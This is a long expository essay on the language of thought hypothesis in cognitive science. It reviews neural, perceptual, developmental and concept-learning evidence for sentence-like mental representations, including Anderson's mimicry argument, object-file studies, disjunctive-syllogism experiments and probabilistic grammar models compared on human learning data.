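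A sum of separate contributions is still a weaker condition than a sum of tensor products. It requires only that each position have some pattern for each location, which makes 18 patterns for three positions and six locations. A tensor product code would build these 18 from six location vectors and three position vectors, so the same location vector would be used for every position. The locations did form a similar ring within each subspace, but they also formed a ring on the screen, so even three unrelated maps of the screen would resemble one another.

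There is good evidence that, in monkeys' short-term memory, the representation of a whole sequence encodes its elements. It is less clear whether this supports the constituent claim about thought. Remembering three places in order is not the same as thinking that something is the case, because no part of the sequence names or describes a thing.

Neither study establishes the operation claim. A classifier can decode information that the rest of the brain never uses. The links to the amygdala and to the monkeys' errors suggest that the brain does use it, but both are correlations. Stronger evidence would come from changing the activity in the second subspace alone and finding that the monkey reproduced a different second location but still got the others right. For the sentences, the corresponding result would be that altering the agent pattern changed how someone understood a sentence.

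The inventory claim is even further from being justified. Frankland and Greene chose the labels "agent" and "patient" before they trained the classifiers. The classifiers' success with a new verb is evidence against a code made up only of verb-specific roles such as *chaser* and *chased*. But whoever acts usually also causes something or moves, and a classifier that identifies agents might be relying on either of these.

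### Whether brains have what a mental language needs

In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (2023), Nina Kazanina and David Poeppel argue that the brain has what it needs for mental symbols, which critics have often denied. Their evidence comes from cells that rats and mice use to find their way around. Border cells fire when the animal is near an edge of its surroundings, and do so in different enclosures. Other cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, whatever the object is. These cells respond to a category or relation regardless of the details of the example, as a symbol must. The brain also combines information from these cells with information about which way the animal is facing.

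This is a good reply to the claim that a neural language of thought is impossible. It raises the prior odds on the hypothesis but is only weak evidence for it, because a brain that worked entirely with maps would need much the same cells. Kazanina and Poeppel's title accurately refers only to the ingredients for a language of thought.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, is more sceptical. He objects to treating neuroscience as a study of mere implementation. An algorithm can run only on a suitable architecture, meaning an organised set of components that lies between the algorithm and the physical hardware and carries out the steps. Evidence about neurons is therefore evidence about which algorithms the mind could be running. He uses such evidence to argue against what he calls the Classical language of thought, whose representations and computations are digital,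 like an ordinary computer's. In his view, neurons don't encode information digitally, so the brain lacks the hardware that the Classical version needs.

He defends a Nonclassical version of the language of thought, on which some human representations share some of the structure of natural language, but the brain encodes them nondigitally and processes them in ways that depend on many features besides syntax. He also limits it mainly to thinking that supports natural language or depends on it, so he would presumably find the rodent evidence unconvincing. He requires constituents that work as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences, which can combine into more complex sentences. Neither border cells nor the monkeys' sequences meet that standard.

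Whether a code is digital is a different question from whether it contains its parts. A digital computer can store and process tensor products, and a nondigital system can have registers. Piccinini's argument therefore doesn't favour Smolensky's way of encoding structure over Frankland and Greene's registers. One might also object that groups of neurons may be digital in the way transistors are. A transistor's voltage varies continuously, and it counts as digital only because the circuit treats a whole range of voltages as the same. Piccinini can fairly ask for evidence that neurons do something similar, since engineers design computers to work this way and nobody designed the brain. But even if he is right, his argument counts only against a particular kind of computation over structured thoughts, and he agrees that people have structured thoughts.

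## Telling sentence-like representations from maps and images

Thoughts can have parts without being much like sentences. A diagram could represent that John loves Mary by an arrow from a dot for John to a dot for Mary, and reversing the arrow would represent that Mary loves John. A mind that used such diagrams would be as systematic as one that used sentences, so systematicity, the pattern that started the debate, doesn't favour either format.

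### Rearranging a map

Suppose a map of a village is a three-by-three grid, with one symbol for the church and one for the well. If the church is in the top row and the well is in the bottom row, the map represents the church as north of the well. Swapping the symbols puts the well north of the church, just as swapping the nouns does in "The church is north of the well". In *The Best Game in Town*, their 2023 defence of the language of thought hypothesis, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum agree with Camp that recombinable parts are not enough for a language of thought, because maps have them too.

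"The church is not north of the well" is harder to put on the map. There are 72 ways to place the two symbols in different squares. The church is in a higher row than the well in 27 of them, in a lower row in 27, and in the same row in 18. The negated sentence is therefore true of 45 layouts, but a map has to show just one. "The church is north or south of the well" is true of 54, so it has the same problem. Someone who knows only one of these facts can't draw the map without adding something she doesn't know.

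| What one wants to represent | Sentence | Map |
|---|---|---|
| The well is north of the church | yes | yes |
| There is also a farm, east of both | yes | yes |
| The church is not north of the well | yes | no |
| The church is north or south of the well | yes | no |
| Every house is north of some well | yes | only by drawing all the houses and wells |
| The church is north of the well, at some distance or other | yes | no |
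| The church is north of the well, the well of the farm, and the farm of the church | yes, though it can't be true | no |

Maps are better than sentences at showing and updating many spatial relations at once. A map of ten landmarks shows the relative positions of all 45 pairs. Moving one symbol updates its relations to the other nine, whereas someone with a list of 45 sentences might have to rewrite nine of them.

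Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, citing Rescorla, note that one could attach logical symbols to maps. For example, crossing out a map might mean that the village is not laid out that way. But each crossed-out map rejects only one layout, so to represent only that the church is not north of the well, one would have to cross out all 27 maps that show it there. The logical structure of such a system would come entirely from the added symbols.

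Philosophers also disagree about whether maps contain predicates. Perhaps a position on the paper names a place and the symbol there describes it, which would make each symbol a little like a sentence. Rescorla and Camp are doubtful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason for doubt is that leaving things off a map can be informative. If a map marks churches and a square has no church symbol, readers will conclude that there is no church there, whereas nobody denies that John is tall just by not saying so.

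Sentences also differ from pictures in having separate parts for an object's colour and shape. Deleting "square" from "That is a pink square object" leaves a sentence about something pink. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch represents both the colour and the shape, so one can't erase the shape and keep the colour.

David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that beliefs are relations to mental maps rather than mental sentences. The main difficulty is that it's hard to see how a map or picture could represent some beliefs, such as the belief that if one singer cancels, either another will replace him or there will be no concert. This is a good reason to think some human thought has a format with logical structure, but not that all of it does. Fodor himself suggested in 1975 that image-like representations exist alongside mental sentences, and most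 cognitive scientists now accept several formats, so the dispute is about which mental systems use which format.

### Anderson's mimicry result

In the 1970s psychologists argued about whether mental images are like pictures or like propositions, meaning abstract structured descriptions that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never settle the question. A claim about representations predicts nothing until one adds a claim about the processes that use them, and two theories with different formats can predict the same behaviour if their processes differ in a way that compensates.

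He supported this with a general construction:

1. Start with any model of how someone performs a task. It has a set of internal representations and three kinds of process. E encodes a stimulus as a representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns a representation into a response.
2. Choose a rival format with its own encoding process, E\*.
3. Find a function *f* that pairs each representation in the first format with a different one in the second. It must pair the two encodings of every stimulus, and there must be a procedure for computing it in reverse.
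4. Let the rival's transformation, T\*, consist of translating a representation back into the first format, applying T, and translating the result forward again.
5. Let the rival's response process, D\*, consist of translating back and applying D.

If *x* is any representation in the original model, and *f*⁻¹ is *f* in reverse, then:

```
E*(stimulus)  =  f(E(stimulus))
T*(f(x))      =  f(T(f⁻¹(f(x))))  =  f(T(x))
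D*(f(x))      =  D(f⁻¹(f(x)))     =  D(x)
```

Whenever the original model is in state *x*, the rival is in the corresponding state *f*(*x*), and the two give the same responses.

Step 3 contains the main assumption, which Anderson calls the preservation of internal distinctions. If the first format represents two stimuli differently, the second must do so too. Anderson also assumes that the rival can work faster than the original, because it has to translate, transform and translate again in the time the original takes for one transformation. He admits that enough knowledge of the brain might rule this out.

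He thought the translation was usually unnecessary anyway, and illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. On an imagery model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells and rotates it in small steps until it is upright. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 25 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 60 degrees needs 150 milliseconds of rotation, and one tilted by 120 degrees needs 300. On a propositional model, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with a statement of how many degrees the letter's axis is from upright. If the process lowers that number by 10 every 25 milliseconds, the times are the same.

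### Reaction times and relative difficulty

Anderson argues that assuming a number changes slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming a grid rotates slowly. The propositional model looks contrived because nothing about a number prevents the mind from replacing 120 with 0 in one step. But a computer can also calculate where every cell of a grid will be after a 120-degree turn without going through the angles in between, so the imagery model too gets its gradual rotation from an assumption about the process.

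Zenon Pylyshyn agreed that we can test a representation only together with a process, but was more hopeful about telling such representation-process pairs apart. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he held that relative complexity is the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same behaviour. If a program needs more steps for one problem than for another, people who run that program should find the first problem harder, and their reaction times or errors may show this.

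Suppose someone learns that the church is north of the well, the well is north of the farm, and so on through ten landmarks in a line. To compare the first with the last, a person who stores the nine sentences has to link them in a chain of eight inferences, while a person who has built a map can look at both ends. Distant pairs should therefore be harder to compare than close ones for someone using the sentences, but no harder for someone using the map. Anderson could make the map account predict the same difficulty by supposing that the map-user moves her attention along the line one landmark at a time. But if she also uses the map to judge distances or plan routes, psychologists can test whether that supposition fits her performance on those tasks too. Theorists have less freedom to adjust a set of processes to fit one task when the same processes have to explain many others.

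Replying to Anderson in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) denied that the theorem supports the conclusion. He rejected the assumption that a reversible function links the states of rival theories, and held that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance. The village map shows how the assumption could fail. A grid and a complete description of it contain the same information, so Anderson's construction works for them. A single map and the sentence "The church is north of the well" do not contain the same information, because the sentence doesn't specify the distance. Someone who hears only that sentence but can store only maps has to supply a distance, and she may later misremember it as something she was told. If she had stored the sentence instead, she would have no distance to misremember.

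Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit merely for accommodating results that favour images. Suppose an imagery theory gave a probability of 0.8 to response times rising steadily with tilt, while a propositional theory gave 0.25 each to times rising steadily, falling, staying level and varying irregularly. Under Bayes' rule, finding a steady rise would favour images by a likelihood ratio of 3.2, even though the propositional theorist can add the slow process afterwards. Anderson replied that theorists seldom derive such predictions rigorously from a format but usually sense that a result fits, and that the prediction belongs to the format and process together.

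That seems right, but the result still counts in favour of the successful pair, and one can then compare the pairs for simplicity and for how well they explain other tasks. Anderson accepted simplicity, efficiency and physiological data as possible grounds for choosing between formats. His theorem shows that a good fit to one task is weak evidence of format unless something else limits the possible processes.

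### Six properties that may go together

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues try to get round this problem by combining many kinds of evidence. They list six properties that make a format more like a language:

- Discrete constituents: separate parts stand for an individual and for each of its features, so one can remove a part and leave the rest.
- Role-filler independence: John is represented in the same way whether he is the lover or the beloved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
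- Predicate-argument structure: one part picks something out and another describes it, and the result can be true or false.
- Logical operators: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: the representations are available for inference, automatically and without the help of a spoken language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

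They don't think every language of thought must have all six properties, and they allow that other formats may share some of them. They claim that the six cluster, so finding some in a system makes it more likely that the others are there too. Each property makes thought more expressive, so selection for expressive thought would tend to favour them together.

Experiments that reveal one sentence-like property, such as abstract content, may look nothing like those that reveal another, such as discrete constituents. If minds use mental sentences, evidence of both properties should keep turning up in the same systems. Proponents of this hypothesis argue that the coincidence would be surprising without it.

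How surprising it would be to find these properties together depends on whether they could have occurred separately. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually count something as having predicate-argument structure only if it also has discrete constituents and role-filler independence. If three unrelated properties each had an even chance of occurring in a system, all three would occur together one time in eight. But if the third required the other two and had an even chance itself, all three would occur together half the time. The argument is stronger for pairs with no such link, such as discrete constituents and abstract content.

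The six properties form a cluster only if many systems have most of them, many have few, and not many fall in between. A system that represents number approximately would be one example with few. A survey mainly of successes can't show how common the mixed cases are.

### Keeping track of objects

One of their best cases is the object file, a representation that the visual system uses to follow an individual object and store information about it. In one kind of experiment, viewers see several identical items, some of which flash to mark them as targets. All the items then move, and the viewers try to track the targets. Viewers can do this even when the items' colours or shapes change, and even when they forget those features altogether. The part of the file that picks out the object must therefore be separable from the parts that describe it.

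Memory experiments suggest that the descriptive parts are separable. Suppose a viewer remembers an object's colour 70 per cent of the time and its orientation 60 per cent of the time. She will remember both on 42 per cent of trials if she forgets them independently, but on 60 per cent if she forgets them together as often as possible. The studies that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite favour independence. People also forget whether a book was open or closed independently of its colour. This independence persists even when they have to repeat words aloud, which makes it hard to describe the objects to themselves.

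People sometimes attach a feature to the wrong object, remembering the red of one shape as the colour of another. We would expect this error if the same symbol for red could attach to either object, as the same word can appear in sentences about either.

Other experiments test what the files contain. The viewer sees a picture in each of two objects. The pictures vanish, the objects move, and a new item appears in one of them. She identifies the item faster if it matches what that object showed before. This happens even if the first item was a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple", so the file seems to store the category and not just the picture's appearance. Association is an unlikely explanation, because seeing "bread" in an object gives no advantage for "butter".

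Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also find a difference like that between the subject and predicate of a sentence. When an object passes behind a screen, viewers take what comes out to be the same object only if it appears at the right place and time, but its colour can change. Location helps to determine which object an object file is about, while colour is often just information about that object. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that colour sometimes helps to identify the object too.

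Maps could explain some of these findings nearly as well as sentences could. In Anne Treisman's model of visual attention, the brain has separate maps for features such as colour and orientation, and it links them through shared locations. These maps could fade independently, and a mistake in linking them would give an object the wrong colour. The apple experiment is harder to explain this way. The stored information moves with the object, so shared locations alone can't link its features. A map theorist would have to add something that follows the object and carries its features along.

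That addition might be little more than an index card with a pointer to the object at the top and a list of features underneath. A card has discrete parts and can combine any feature with any object, so the evidence supports the constituent claim for object files. It's less clear that a card is a sentence. As far as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know, nobody has studied whether object files can contain logical operators, which are what maps most clearly lack.

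### Reasoning by elimination

Logic is easier to look for in reasoning than in perception. If a toy is in one of two cups and the first cup is empty, the toy must be in the second. Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism: *A or B*; *not A*; therefore *B*. To make the inference by logic, a thinker needs something that means "or" and something that means "not".

In Josep Call's version of the test, the experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows the participant that one cup is empty. Two-year-old children and a surprising number of animals choose the other cup. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out in 2016 that participants could do this without logic. A child might have two unrelated thoughts, that there may be a reward in cup A and that there may be one in cup B. When she sees that A is empty, she drops the first thought and acts on the second.

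Mody and Carey therefore used four cups and two rewards. The experimenter hides one reward in the first pair of cups and the other in the second pair, then shows that one cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. A child who has only a separate "maybe here" thought about each cup would rule out the empty cup but have no reason to prefer any of the remaining three.

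Brian Leahy and Carey have since suggested another way to succeed with two cups. The participant imagines the reward in one location and treats that as the real one, imagining the other only if the first turns out to be wrong. With four cups, she imagines one location in each pair. A fourth possibility is a map that weights each cup by how likely it is to contain a reward, with the weights in each pair always adding up to 1. When one cup turns out to be empty, its partner's weight rises from a half to 1.

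| Strategy | Chooses the other cup, two cups | Chooses the certain cup, four cups |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | always | always |
| Separate thoughts of "maybe here" | always | 1 time in 3 |
| One imagined location for each reward | always | 1 time in 2 |
| Map with weights | always | always |

The two-cup test can't separate any of these strategies, but four cups help a good deal. Suppose a child chooses the certain cup on eight of ten trials, and that lapses limit a logical reasoner to 90 per cent success. The result then favours logic over separate "maybes" by about 64 to 1, and over a single imagined location by about 4.4 to 1. It doesn't favour logic over the weighted map if the map-user is equally prone to lapses.

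In Mody and Carey's study, three- and five-year-olds succeeded with four cups, and the five-year-olds did best. Two-and-a-half-year-olds failed, although children that age succeed with two cups. Griffin, an African grey parrot, did better than five-year-olds. He chose the certain cup on nearly every trial of a modified version, where guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. Baboons had more moderate success.

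The toddlers' failure is a problem for the view that infants already reason logically. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that keeping track of four cups and two rewards overloads the toddlers' memory, or that they choose impulsively. Griffin's success fits the first suggestion, because animals that outperform children on this task tend to have better visual memory. Carey and her colleagues have also suggested that toddlers may struggle specifically with negation. Disjunctive syllogism requires negation, so that explanation would not support the view that toddlers can already perform it.

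Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues gave twelve-month-olds an easier task in 2018. The infants saw two objects, such as a snake and a ball, go behind a screen. One was then removed in a cup that hid which it was. When the snake appeared from behind the screen, an infant could work out that the ball was in the cup, and the infants looked longer if the cup turned out to contain the wrong object. When adults who drew this inference first had enough information to do so, their pupils widened and their eyes moved to the object that was still hidden. The infants reacted in the same way.

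Longer looking on its own has a simpler explanation. Once the snake has appeared, an infant who keeps one file for each object may just match the remaining file to the remaining place, without representing "or" or "not". The similarity to adults is stronger evidence, but adults may be matching files too. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that adults might use both logic and imagination in this task. They prefer the logical explanation partly because adults can certainly make the inference, but people don't always use logic when something easier would do.

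Two later studies are evidence for a more general ability. In one, twelve-month-olds used the same kind of elimination to work out which of two hidden objects a person was reaching for, given what that person liked. In the other, two-and-a-half-year-olds made similar eye movements when they ruled out an option while learning a word, learning about another person, or responding to explicit negation. A general process for ruling out options on a list would explain their success at learning words, which a map of locations would not, and such a list is closer to a disjunction than a map is.

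Researchers also dispute whether animals can consider two possibilities at once. Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees two boxes, each with a rope attached, and put a reward in one. A chimpanzee that pulled only one rope lost access to the other box. The animals usually pulled both ropes when the boxes were opaque and only one when they could see inside. This is hard to explain if they imagined the reward in just one box. Yet when an experimenter drops a reward into a tube that divides into two branches, chimpanzees and children under four place a hand under only one opening. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that watching the reward fall may encourage them to imagine a single path. This explanation is plausible, but they give no independent evidence for it, and Carey herself doubts their richer interpretation of the infant and animal results.

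### Replies to the 2023 defence

In a commentary published with *The Best Game in Town*, Chalmers accepts the paper's evidence for structured representation but argues that the paper hasn't supported symbolic computation, because almost nothing in its six properties concerns how the mind computes. Discrete constituents alone don't meet his test for a computational language of thought, so the paper would need a seventh property. For example, a language model can represent "Biden is president" as a sequence with a separate vector for each word, but it computes on the individual numbers in those vectors, which often have no clear meaning on their own.

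Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely partly on models that combine logical symbols with probability and that match how people learn new concepts. Chalmers objects that such models usually specify what the mind computes, not the steps it takes. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues had argued that a model which fits behaviour better than its rivals gives some, though not conclusive, evidence that the mind contains something like the model's parts. Anderson's result is a reason to draw that inference cautiously.

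Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, is more critical. He argues that people's performance fits the predictions of the language-of-thought hypothesis badly. For example, literate children can count the words in a spoken sentence but illiterate children can't, which is surprising if words correspond to discrete parts of thoughts. In a study he conducted with Lilia Rissman, participants had to discover that they should sort pictures by who was acting and who was acted on. About 40 per cent failed to do so in the allotted time, and those who succeeded applied the rule more readily to typical agents and to pictures like the ones they had trained on.

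The 40 per cent aren't strong evidence against role-filler independence, because someone can see who is chasing whom without guessing that this is the basis for sorting. The typicality effect is a bigger problem for independence. If the role of agent were the same whatever filled it, a poor example of an agent should fill it as well as a good one. Smolensky's view that symbolic rules only approximate a continuous system predicts graded effects like this. Defenders of mental sentences can attribute these effects to the sorting process, but then they need to say what result would have counted against their view.

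Lupyan adds that children under about five find it very hard to learn categories based on even simple logical rules, and that adults struggle with "one or the other but not both". He suspects that logical thinking is a skill people acquire, partly through language. Experiments on adults provide some evidence against this. When asked only whether a conclusion is believable, people are slower to reject "Penguins fly" when it follows from "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds" than when it is the conclusion of an invalid argument. So they seem to register the logical form even when doing so hinders the task. The effect persists when people do a second task at the same time, which makes deliberate reasoning an unlikely cause. Lupyan could reply that acquired skills also become automatic, as reading does.

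Fei Xu argued in 2019 that infants' object representations don't have a sentence-like format. An experiment she and Carey published in 1996 gives one reason. A duck comes out from behind a screen and goes back, and then a ball does the same. Twelve-month-olds expect to find two objects behind the screen, but ten-month-olds don't. If the younger infants' object files contained symbols for *duck* and *ball*, the infants should have been able to use those symbols to count the objects.

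Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that younger infants can succeed with help. Ten-month-olds succeed when the categories are socially important to them, and four-month-olds succeed after being shown what each object is for, for example that a marker draws and a knife cuts. This shows that the ability can appear much earlier than the original experiment suggested, but infants who receive no such help may still lack the relevant symbols rather than merely fail to use them, since the demonstration may lead infants to form a representation they didn't have before.

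Some critics accept the language of thought as a useful model but not as a description of what happens in the mind. Scientists likewise use Bayes' theorem to model perception, though few believe that the brain writes out the theorem and fills in the numbers. These critics also think the six properties are too loosely defined. If Treisman's feature maps have enough of them to count as a language of thought, the hypothesis excludes little. If they don't, its defenders still have to show that sentences explain object files better than maps do.

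In *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, their reply to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) maintain that abstract, symbolic, compositional codes are a common thread in the evidence, and they emphasise the specific empirical questions that remain. One such question is whether an object file can record that something is not red without recording any other colour. Ordinary feature maps would have difficulty representing this, and so would a card that lists only the features an object has. Good evidence that the visual system stores such information would therefore be a much better reason to call object files sentences than more evidence that people forget colour and orientation separately.

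## Recovering primitives and rules from learning data

Even good evidence that a thought has sentence-like parts doesn't show which parts it has, such as whether *loves* or *is loved by* is the primitive. Psychologists have looked for an answer in how people learn new concepts. If a concept is easier to learn when people can express it briefly in their mental language, then which concepts they find easy or hard is indirect evidence about the vocabulary and grammar of that language.

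### Grammars as theories of what is easy to learn

In a typical experiment, people see objects that differ in colour, shape and size, and must work out from examples which ones a made-up word applies to. Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that a rule is harder to learn the longer its shortest logical formula is. According to Szymanik's *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, formula length accounts for half of the variance in Feldman's data.

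Probabilistic models of the language of thought build this preference for short formulas into a theory of learning. They start with a grammar that generates formulas step by step. A step might insert a feature such as *red*, or it might insert *and* along with two gaps for further steps to fill. Each kind of step has a probability, and the prior probability of a formula *h* under a grammar *G* is the product of the probabilities of the steps that produce it:

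P(h | G) = P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(last step)

Every extra step multiplies the total by a number below 1, so longer formulas generally get lower priors. Bayes' rule then adjusts the probabilities as labelled examples come in:

P(h | examples, G) ∝ P(h | G) × P(label 1 | h) × … × P(label n | h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The later terms, the likelihoods, are high when the formula gives the labels the learner has seen.

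Noah Goodman and colleagues' rational-rules model of 2008 was an influential early version. As *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) describes it, the model assumes that people write every rule in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by *or*, where each alternative is a set of features joined by *and*. The model accounted for classic findings about which rules are hard and for graded judgements in new experiments.

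Judgments can be graded because the learner spreads belief over several formulas. Someone who gives a probability of 0.7 to a rule that includes red squares and 0.3 to one that excludes them will be about 70 per cent confident that a red square belongs, although neither rule allows degrees of membership. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, treat combining exact rules with probabilities as the main attraction of the approach, since human knowledge is both productive and graded. The combination also gives defenders of mental sentences a partial answer to Lupyan, who took graded performance as evidence against such sentences.

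### Exactly one of two features

A simple grammar might have two features, *red* and *square*, and the connectives *and*, *or* and *not*. If each step inserts a feature with probability 1/2 (1/4 for each feature) and otherwise a connective (1/6 for each), then "red and square", which uses one connective and two features, has a prior of 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/96.

"Exactly one of red and square" has no formula that short. One of the shortest is "(red or square) and not (red and square)", which mentions a feature four times and uses four connectives. Its prior is (1/4)⁴ × (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 331,776. But suppose the mind also has a primitive for exclusive-or, *xor*, which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. "Red xor square" mentions a feature only twice. If the four connectives now have a probability of 1/8 each, the priors are as follows, counting one formula for each rule:

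| Rule | With *and*, *or*, *not* | With *xor* as well |
|---|---|---|
| Both red and square | 1 in 96 | 1 in 128 |
| Red or square or both | 1 in 96 | 1 in 128 |
| Exactly one of the two | 1 in 331,776 | 1 in 128 |

The extra primitive makes one rule much cheaper and the others slightly more expensive, because *and* and *or* now have more competition.

Suppose the true rule is "exactly one", and a learner is deciding between it and "red or square or both". The two rules give the same label to every object except red squares. The learner expects each label to follow the rule 80 per cent of the time and to be a coin toss otherwise, so that 90 per cent of labels are right. Each red square labelled "no" then shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards "exactly one". Without *xor*, the odds start at 3,456 to 1 against "exactly one", and the learner needs four such examples to prefer it. With *xor*,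 the odds start even and one example is enough. If a quarter of the objects are red squares, the learner will see sixteen objects on average without *xor* and four with it.

The rule "both red and square" should take about equally long to learn whether or not *xor* is a primitive, so an experimenter can use it as a baseline. If people learn "exactly one" much more slowly than "both", that is evidence against *xor* as a primitive, and if they learn the two about equally fast, that is evidence for it. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that neither rule is simpler independently of the language. This is why learning difficulty can be evidence about the language.

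### How difficulty can mislead

The inference depends on the weights as well as the list of primitives. A mind could have *xor* but use it very rarely. If its probability in the example were 1 in 20,736 instead of 1 in 8, "red xor square" would have a prior of 1 in 331,776, the same as the longer formula. A test with this rule then could not distinguish a mind that rarely uses *xor* from one that lacks it. More complicated rules could still help distinguish them. Expressing "an odd number of red, square and large" with *and*, *or* and *not* takes ten mentions of features, because the formula for two of the features has to appear twice in the formula for all three. With *xor* it takes three mentions, however rarely the mind uses *xor*.

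People may also invent abbreviations. *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought* (2018) reports a concept-learning experiment in which people quickly turned expressions they often used into new symbols. A model predicted their learning times well. The more an expression had shortened earlier descriptions, the more likely the model was to store it. A participant who had learned a few "exactly one" rules might therefore find the next one easy without having started with *xor* as a primitive. The paper notes that this flexibility makes the language harder to identify.

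Strictly speaking, an abbreviation is not a primitive, because the mind builds it from other concepts. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, give the example of a word-learning model in which *lift* means causing something to go up. But they note that researchers who study how systems build up libraries of definitions often call anything with a name a "primitive". This looser usage fits learning data better, because the data mostly show which expressions are short for the learner at the time. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that adults' effective primitives may include operations learned in childhood.

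Some concepts are easier to learn for reasons other than formula length. One of the oldest findings in this field is that people learn "circle and blue" faster than "circle or blue", although the formulas are equally long. Fewer objects are both circular and blue, so each positive example gives the learner more information, and even an ideal learner with no preference between the formulas could learn the first one sooner. The finding therefore doesn't establish that *and* has a higher weight than *or*. People also find "blue or green" easier than "circle or blue", perhaps because they need to attend only to colour. They can also score well with a rule that is only close to the right one, such as picking every object that ties for largest when the right rule requires a single largest object.

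### The invariance theorem

A theorem about description length seems to promise a way round the dependence on language. Call a language universal if it can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x* in a language *U*, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program in *U* that produces *x*. For any two universal languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*:

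|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This holds because one can write an interpreter in *U* that runs programs written in *V*. The shortest program for *x* in *U* is therefore no longer than this interpreter plus the shortest program for *x* in *V*. The same is true with *U* and *V* swapped, so *c* doesn't depend on *x* and need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters.

The constant hardly matters for long descriptions. If *c* is 500 bits, two languages can differ by at most 0.05 per cent over something that takes a million bits to describe. The concepts in learning experiments have far shorter descriptions. The base-2 logarithm of the inverse of a prior gives a length in bits, so in the example the formula for "exactly one" is about 18 bits long without *xor* and 7 bits long with it. Those 11 bits matter greatly to a learner, but a theorem that allows differences of up to 500 bits does not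 constrain them. Two universal languages could even put all the concepts in an experiment in opposite orders of length.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, add that the theorem only moves the arbitrary choice to the encoding. Measuring the complexity of a meaning this way requires first encoding it as a string of ones and zeros, and different encodings can rank the same meanings differently by complexity.

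The theorem does not cover languages that have only Boolean connectives (*and*, *or*, *not* and the like), because these are not universal. The length of a category's shortest description can differ greatly between them. Four yes-or-no features give 16 kinds of object, and so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible categories. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that a language with nine connectives can express each of these categories in at most eight symbols. A language with only *nand* ("not both") needs up to sixteen, and one with only *or* and *not* needs up to thirty-five.

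A universal language that lacks *xor* can define it once from its other primitives and afterwards refer to it by name. A person who forms abbreviations does much the same. To detect which primitives that person started with, an experimenter would have to test the person before they had formed the definition, but most experiments use adults, who may already have done so.

### Learning what *wudsy* means

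Piantadosi and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison of inventories on human data. They asked 1,596 people online to learn one or more of 108 concepts, each named by the alien word *wudsy*. The concepts ranged from "blue" to "every other object with the same shape is blue". For each concept, participants saw 25 sets of one to five objects and said which objects in each set were wudsy, giving about 75 answers. After each set, the correct answers appeared and stayed on the screen, and participants who had made a mistake had to wait five seconds. Participants got 78 per cent of answers right, compared with 56 per cent for guessing at the correct base rate.

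Because people gave answers throughout learning, the experimenters could compare models on which mistakes people made and when. This addresses some of the problems about difficulty, since a run of uninformative examples that misleads people should also mislead a good model. Their model also allowed for random answers, a general preference for saying yes or no, and forgetting, with separate rates for positive and negative examples.

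Each concept came with two lists of examples, shown to different people. For each inventory, the researchers adjusted the weights and other parameters to fit people's answers on one list, then tested the model's predictions on the other. The table gives results for the concepts that need only Boolean connectives, and scores closer to zero are better. *Iff* ("if and only if") is true when its two sides are both true or both false, so "exactly one of red and square" can be written as "not (red iff square)", which mentions each feature only once. Horn clauses are rules of the form "if this and this, then that", which are popular in artificial intelligence.

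| Inventory or model | Score on new lists | Variance explained in individual responses | Variance explained in average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *and, or, not, implies, iff* | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| *and, or, not, iff* | −16,305 | 88% | 64% |
| *or*-groups joined by *and* | −16,332 | 89% | 69% |
| *and*-groups joined by *or* | −16,344 | 89% | 66% |
| *and, or, not* | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
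| *and, or, not, implies* | −16,441 | 87% | 70% |
| Horn clauses joined by *and* | −16,482 | 87% | 65% |
| *nand* only | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
| *nor* only | −16,860 | 85% | 58% |
| Richest inventory, no preference for simple rules | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |
| Similarity to earlier examples, no rules | −23,634 | 55% | 15% |

The results are good evidence that people in this task form rules and prefer short ones. Removing the preference for simplicity worsens the fit by nearly 3,000 points, and removing rules altogether worsens it by over 7,000. The choice between inventories matters much less, because most of the models' success comes from assumptions they share. Even the implausible *nand* inventory explains 84 per cent of the variance in individual responses, compared with 88 per cent for the best-fitting one.

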